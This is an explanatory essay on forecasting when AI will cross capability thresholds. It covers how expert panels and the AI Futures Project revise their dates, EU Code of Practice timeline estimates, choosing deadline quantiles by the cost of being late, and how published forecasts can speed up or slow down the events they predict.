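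How far to revise a forecast depends heavily on the exact figure. If the true acceleration were 1.3, the low end of what METR thought unsurprising, and AI caused 80% of it, the AI speed-up would be about 1.24. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose estimates the team respects, had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for this year, so forecasters would have had almost no reason to update. At 1.7, they had strong reason to. Some move towards earlier dates seems right to me, because the public benchmark evidence supports it even without the redacted material. A three-year move in Lifland's median within three months relies much more on trusting METR's judgement.

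### The same people, nine months apart

LEAP's panel changed its forecast far less, though it answered before METR's report. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. Each panellist assigned probabilities to the ten levels of a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

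| Group | Mean level, 2025 | Mean level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Most of the rise probably came from new evidence, or from people rethinking old evidence. The institute compared only people who had answered both times, so a changed panel can't explain the rise. The passing of time can't explain much of it either, because the target year stayed at 2040 and was still well over a decade away.

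The average forecast can change little even when individual forecasts change a lot. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of the experts and superforecasters stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a level. A level is the distance from electricity to agriculture, so about a quarter of these people changed their forecasts substantially, but their changes nearly cancelled out. Some may have forgotten their first answer. The institute could estimate how much of the change is noise by asking a few people again after two weeks.

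LEAP's members are not necessarily steadier forecasters than the AI Futures Project's. A rating for 2040 naturally moves less than a date expected within a year or two, and someone could move their date for automated research three years earlier without changing their rating at all. Asking the same LEAP members the AGI question again would allow a fairer comparison.

### Revising honestly

A panel should revise its forecast on fixed dates. If it publishes only when something dramatic happens, it will overlook the quiet months, which ought to push the forecast later. The AI Futures Project planned quarterly updates, but its second came in mid-August, and it published the November one five days after METR's report, warning that the haste might have left errors in the modelling. An urgent update can be worth that risk, provided the panel labels it as urgent and still publishes the regular one.

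Old forecasts should stay online unchanged. The AI Futures Project does this well. Its website lets readers overlay a member's forecast on the previous one, so they don't have to rely on memory or newspaper reports.

The panel should also show how much each cause contributed to a change in its forecast. It can run last quarter's method on the new data, then switch to the new method, and publish the forecast date after each step. It can also report the result for continuing members separately from the result for all members. Readers could then see whether, for example, a three-year delay came mostly from a revised model or from a new member.

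Definitions are the easiest part of a forecast to change without noticing. The AI Futures Project's 2025 story used a "superhuman coder", its later model used the slightly weaker Automated Coder, and its November headline was about a Superhuman AI Researcher. In 2026 the forecasters also found that they had been answering slightly different questions. Some had assumed that AI would progress as fast as technically possible, although their published notes implied that they had allowed for slowdowns. From August, all of them assumed no slowdown. This clarification is sensible, but it could make dates earlier even if nobody's view of the technology changed. When a panel needs a new definition, it should ask both the old and new questions for at least one round.

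Ana, Ben and Chen could publish this notice in January 2029: "No AI system has met our criteria, which have not changed since 2026. Ana's forecast has therefore failed. Ben and Chen stand by theirs. Our median date moves from 2031 to 2034, the middle of a two-year gap in which neither Ben nor Chen expects a system to meet the criteria."

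## Using threshold dates in safety rules and plans

The European Union already asks AI developers to forecast when their models will become more dangerous. Its AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks and biological weapons. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives these companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. According to CSET, signatories face less paperwork and have more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

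Signatories sort the dangers of their models into tiers that they define themselves, mostly by what a model can do, so a model that reaches a new tier has crossed a capability threshold. Under Measure 1.1 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories should give "estimates of timelines" for each risk that has tiers, covering when they "reasonably foresee that they will have a model" above the highest tier any of their models has already reached.

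A company's estimates "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions", so it doesn't have to name a single date. It must justify its estimates and state its assumptions and uncertainties. It may also take into account "aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers", so competing developers can forecast together.

Under the measure, a company forecasts when it will *have* a model, so a model that never leaves the laboratory counts. But the measure doesn't define how likely a crossing must be before a company can "reasonably foresee" it. If Ana, Ben and Chen were forecasting for a developer and used the linear pool, they could report 2027.6 (their 10% quantile), 2031 (their median) or the range from 2027.6 to 2042. All three answers seem to satisfy the Code, although a regulator would prepare very differently for 2027 than for 2031.

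Signatories must keep their estimates up to date. They reassess their safety frameworks at least every twelve months, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate, and record how and why they changed it. Under the Code, regulators will treat information about future developments as subject to change, so signatories aren't bound by their estimates.

### What the signatories have disclosed

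The companies and the Commission's AI Office use the Signatory Taskforce to discuss how to apply the Code. The taskforce took up aggregate forecasts in March 2026, but the signatories don't appear to have published a joint forecast since then. Its fourth meeting, in July, covered the safety and copyright chapters, according to the European Commission. CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* does not list forecasting among the topics. In late August, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. The safety questions covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of released models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

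OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of the framework it wrote for the Code, describes three tiers for biological and chemical risks but gives no dates for reaching them. The second tier has the same wording as OpenAI's High threshold, which the GPT-6.2 models already meet, so the date the Code now requires from OpenAI is presumably for the third tier, which closely matches the company's Critical level.

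xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) mentions risk tiers without listing them, and gives no timelines either. The closest thing to a public date may be OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, but that is a goal with no stated probability.

The companies may still have made the estimates. Under the Code, the AI Office receives an unredacted copy of each framework within five business days of its confirmation, so the dates could be in versions that the public can't see. That would help the AI Office, but not a biosecurity agency or outside forecaster who wanted to check them.

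METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, includes a section for estimated timelines to higher tiers. An early version placed a model in a higher cyber tier once it could solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. Forecasters can extrapolate a measure like that, and others can score their forecasts. People could more easily disagree about whether a model has reached OpenAI's third cyber tier, which includes breaking into "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help.

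### Choosing a date by the cost of being wrong

Suppose a biosecurity agency must choose a deadline, d, for having its safeguards in place. If AI crosses the threshold after d, the agency pays a for each year that the safeguards are in place before they are needed. If AI crosses the threshold before d, people are unprotected until d, and each year of that causes harm valued at b.

Now suppose the agency considers moving the deadline slightly later. With probability 1 − F(d), AI will not have crossed the threshold by the deadline, and the agency saves some of the cost of preparing early. With probability F(d), AI will already have crossed it, and the delay leaves people unprotected for longer. For each year of delay, the expected cost therefore changes by

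bF(d) − a(1 − F(d))

At first F(d) is small and this is negative, so waiting saves money. The best deadline is the point at which it reaches zero:

F(d) = a/(a + b)

If each year the deadline is late does nine times as much harm as each year it is early, F(d) = 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, and the agency should use the 10% quantile. The median is the best deadline only if early and late years are equally harmful.

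| Cost of a late year, compared with an early one | Best quantile | Linear pool | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 2031 | 2033 |
| 3 times | 25% | 2028.5 | 2031.7 |
| 9 times | 10% | 2027.6 | 2030.9 |
| 19 times | 5% | 2027.3 | 2030.6 |

Choosing the wrong quantile can more than double the expected loss. If the linear pool is right and each year late is nine times as bad as each year early, a 2027.6 deadline has an expected loss equal to 5.7 years of early preparation. For a 2031 deadline, the panel's consensus date, the expected loss is 13.7 years.

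The choice of pooling rule moves the 10% deadline by more than three years, while doubling the cost ratio from 9 to about 19 moves it by only a few months. If an agency isn't sure which rule to trust, using 2030.9 when the linear pool is right would make its costs 7.4 higher than necessary, compared with 3.0 for using 2027.6 when quantile averaging is right. Of these two deadlines, it should choose the earlier unless it is more than about 70% sure that quantile averaging is right.

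The agency also has to allow time to prepare before the deadline. If a law on DNA screening needs two years to pass and take effect, a deadline of August 2027 means work should have started in August 2025. The agency would have to start at once and look for faster measures in the meantime. With the quantile-averaging deadline of November 2030, it could wait until late 2028 to start.

The cost ratio is itself an estimate. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study estimated that AI without safeguards could add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. At that risk, a year without safeguards would cause at least 1,200 expected deaths (1.2% of 100,000). If a government values preventing a death at $10 million, the loss is at least $12 billion. If safeguards cost about $1.3 billion a year, that is at least nine times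 the cost of preparing early. If the much lower risk estimate in the institute's later survey is right, a year without safeguards costs far less, and the agency can use a later quantile of the forecast.

The formula also assumes that every late year is equally harmful. If being late at all did an extra one-off harm that outweighed the burden of six years of early preparation, the best deadline under the linear pool would be the start of 2027, the earliest date that anyone on the panel considers possible.

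### Can developers forecast themselves?

A developer has an interest in the dates forecast for capability thresholds. A distant date makes missing safeguards look less urgent, while an early one may impress investors. The developer also has some control over the outcome, because it defines the capability tiers and decides whether its model has reached them. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that the AI Office still depends partly on companies' own criteria. Companies decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and no rule requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy to make such choices visible.

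Excluding developers would be worse, because nobody else knows what they plan to train. The AI Office can compare developers' dates with those of an outside panel and ask them to explain any large gap. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand documents and run its own evaluations, so it doesn't have to accept a company's judgment of whether its model has reached a tier.

The AI Office could also ask every company for its 10% quantile and score it later with LEAP's S-score. For a 10% quantile, this score penalises each year the crossing comes before the stated date nine times as heavily as each year it comes after. The agency in the example weighs the two errors in the same ratio, so a company that tried to get the best score would give the agency the date it needs. A score that arrives years later is a weak incentive for a company with billions of dollars at stake, but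 it would expose a company that kept giving dates that were too late.

### Shared forecasts, secrets and conformity

A company's estimate can reveal when it expects to finish training a model and how good it expects the model to be. EU law requires the AI Office to keep commercial secrets confidential, but publishing an average of the companies' dates could still let one company work out another's. If two companies' dates average 2029 and one company said 2031, it knows that the other said 2027. This is harder to do when more companies contribute. An independent organisation could also collect the dates and publish only a rounded range.

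Companies that see a shared forecast may also copy it. If every framework gives 2030 because the joint survey did, the AI Office has only one forecast, though it appears to have several independent ones. As with any panel, the safeguard is to collect each company's private forecast before showing it the others.

Company forecasts are also worth combining. Under the Code, each company forecasts for its own models, but a biosecurity agency usually needs to know when *any* company will cross the threshold. Suppose three companies each put their own chance of crossing it by 2028 at 20%. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one crosses it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If either all three cross it or none do, the chance is 20%. Whoever combines the forecasts therefore has to judge how closely the companies' progress is linked.

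### When a date changes what it predicts

A published date can make the event come earlier, because a developer that reads its rivals will cross a threshold in 2028 may hurry to get there first. At its July meeting, the taskforce discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover cases where a company considers advancing its models because competitors are releasing potentially unsafe systems. The AI Office wants companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, CADE Project reports. A company could cite a forecast of what competitors will do as a reason to use one.

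An early date can also lead governments to slow AI down. Suppose AI would cross the threshold in 2031 if nobody reacted to the forecast, but stricter rules delay the crossing by three months for each year the published date falls before 2035. Publishing 2031 would move the crossing to 2032, and publishing 2032 would move it to 2031.75. The forecast matches the actual crossing only if the panel publishes 2031.8, so an honest panel that understood the reaction would publish that date.

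Racing has the opposite effect. Suppose the crossing instead comes six months earlier for each year that the published date falls before 2033. A forecast of 2031 then moves the crossing to 2030, a revised forecast of 2030 moves it to 2029.5, and further revisions converge on 2029.

Nobody knows the size of either effect, and one more forecast among dozens probably changes little. An official estimate from all the leading developers could matter more. Giving it only to the AI Office would reduce the risk of a race, but outsiders could not then check it or use it to prepare.

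Preparation mostly affects when harm occurs, not when AI reaches the capability. If DNA screening stops an attack that would otherwise have happened in 2030, a forecast of harm in 2030 will look wrong even though it was useful. A forecast of when a model first reaches a capability tier can still be scored normally, which is another reason to publish the two dates separately.

### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

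The AI Futures Project's dates since August 2026 have assumed that neither companies nor governments deliberately slow AI down. A reader who misses this condition will mistake the dates for forecasts of what will happen.

Suppose the linear pool of Ana, Ben and Chen's forecasts also assumes no slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that prevents any crossing until at least 2040. The unconditional probability of a crossing by any date before 2040 is then 70% of the pool's figure. The 10% date moves from 2027.6 to 2027.9, about three months, but the median moves from 2031 to 2036.4. An agency using the 10% date can almost ignore the condition, but a newspaper that reports the median without it would be more than five years too early.

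Which forecast to use depends on who might cause the slowdown. The agency preparing for a crossing should use the unconditional forecast, because it has to deal with whatever other people decide. A government considering whether to slow AI down should use the forecast that assumes no slowdown. Otherwise it might see a late date and conclude that it need not act, when the date was late only because the forecasters expected it to act.

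### RAND's advice to plan for several futures

Sarma and colleagues advise planners to prepare for several futures instead of a single date, and to set triggers, which are events that would lead them to reassess their plans.

For the example panel, the futures could be a crossing before 2029, between 2029 and 2033, or after 2035. Compulsory DNA screening might be worthwhile in all three. Strict limits on who can use the most capable models would be more disruptive, so they might wait for a trigger. One suitable trigger would be the next generation of models succeeding on unfamiliar problems, which Ana expects and Chen doesn't.

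A trigger must leave enough time to respond. If a law takes two years and the trigger comes one year before the threshold is crossed, the law will be a year late. Sometimes there is no warning at all, as with the virology forecast. Slow measures therefore still need a forecast date, while those a developer can switch on within a week can mostly rely on triggers.

Besides timeline estimates, the Code requires quick evaluations of a model at "trigger points" that each company chooses. METR suggests running them whenever effective compute doubles, after each stage of later training, and before giving a model new tools. A company could revise its timeline estimate at the same points. Waiting for the yearly reassessment would often be too slow, given that Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved about three years earlier between August and November 2026.

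RAND's advice leaves the forecaster to estimate how likely each future is and how much warning each trigger would give. Without those probabilities, a planner can list the three futures but can't tell how much to spend on preparing for the first. A legislature also has to write a date into a law, even if it has considered several futures. If it chooses August 2027 because acting too late would be so harmful, it should explain that the panel gives a 90% chance that AI will not have crossed the threshold by then. Otherwise, if the date passes and AI hasn't done so, people may wrongly conclude that the forecast failed.
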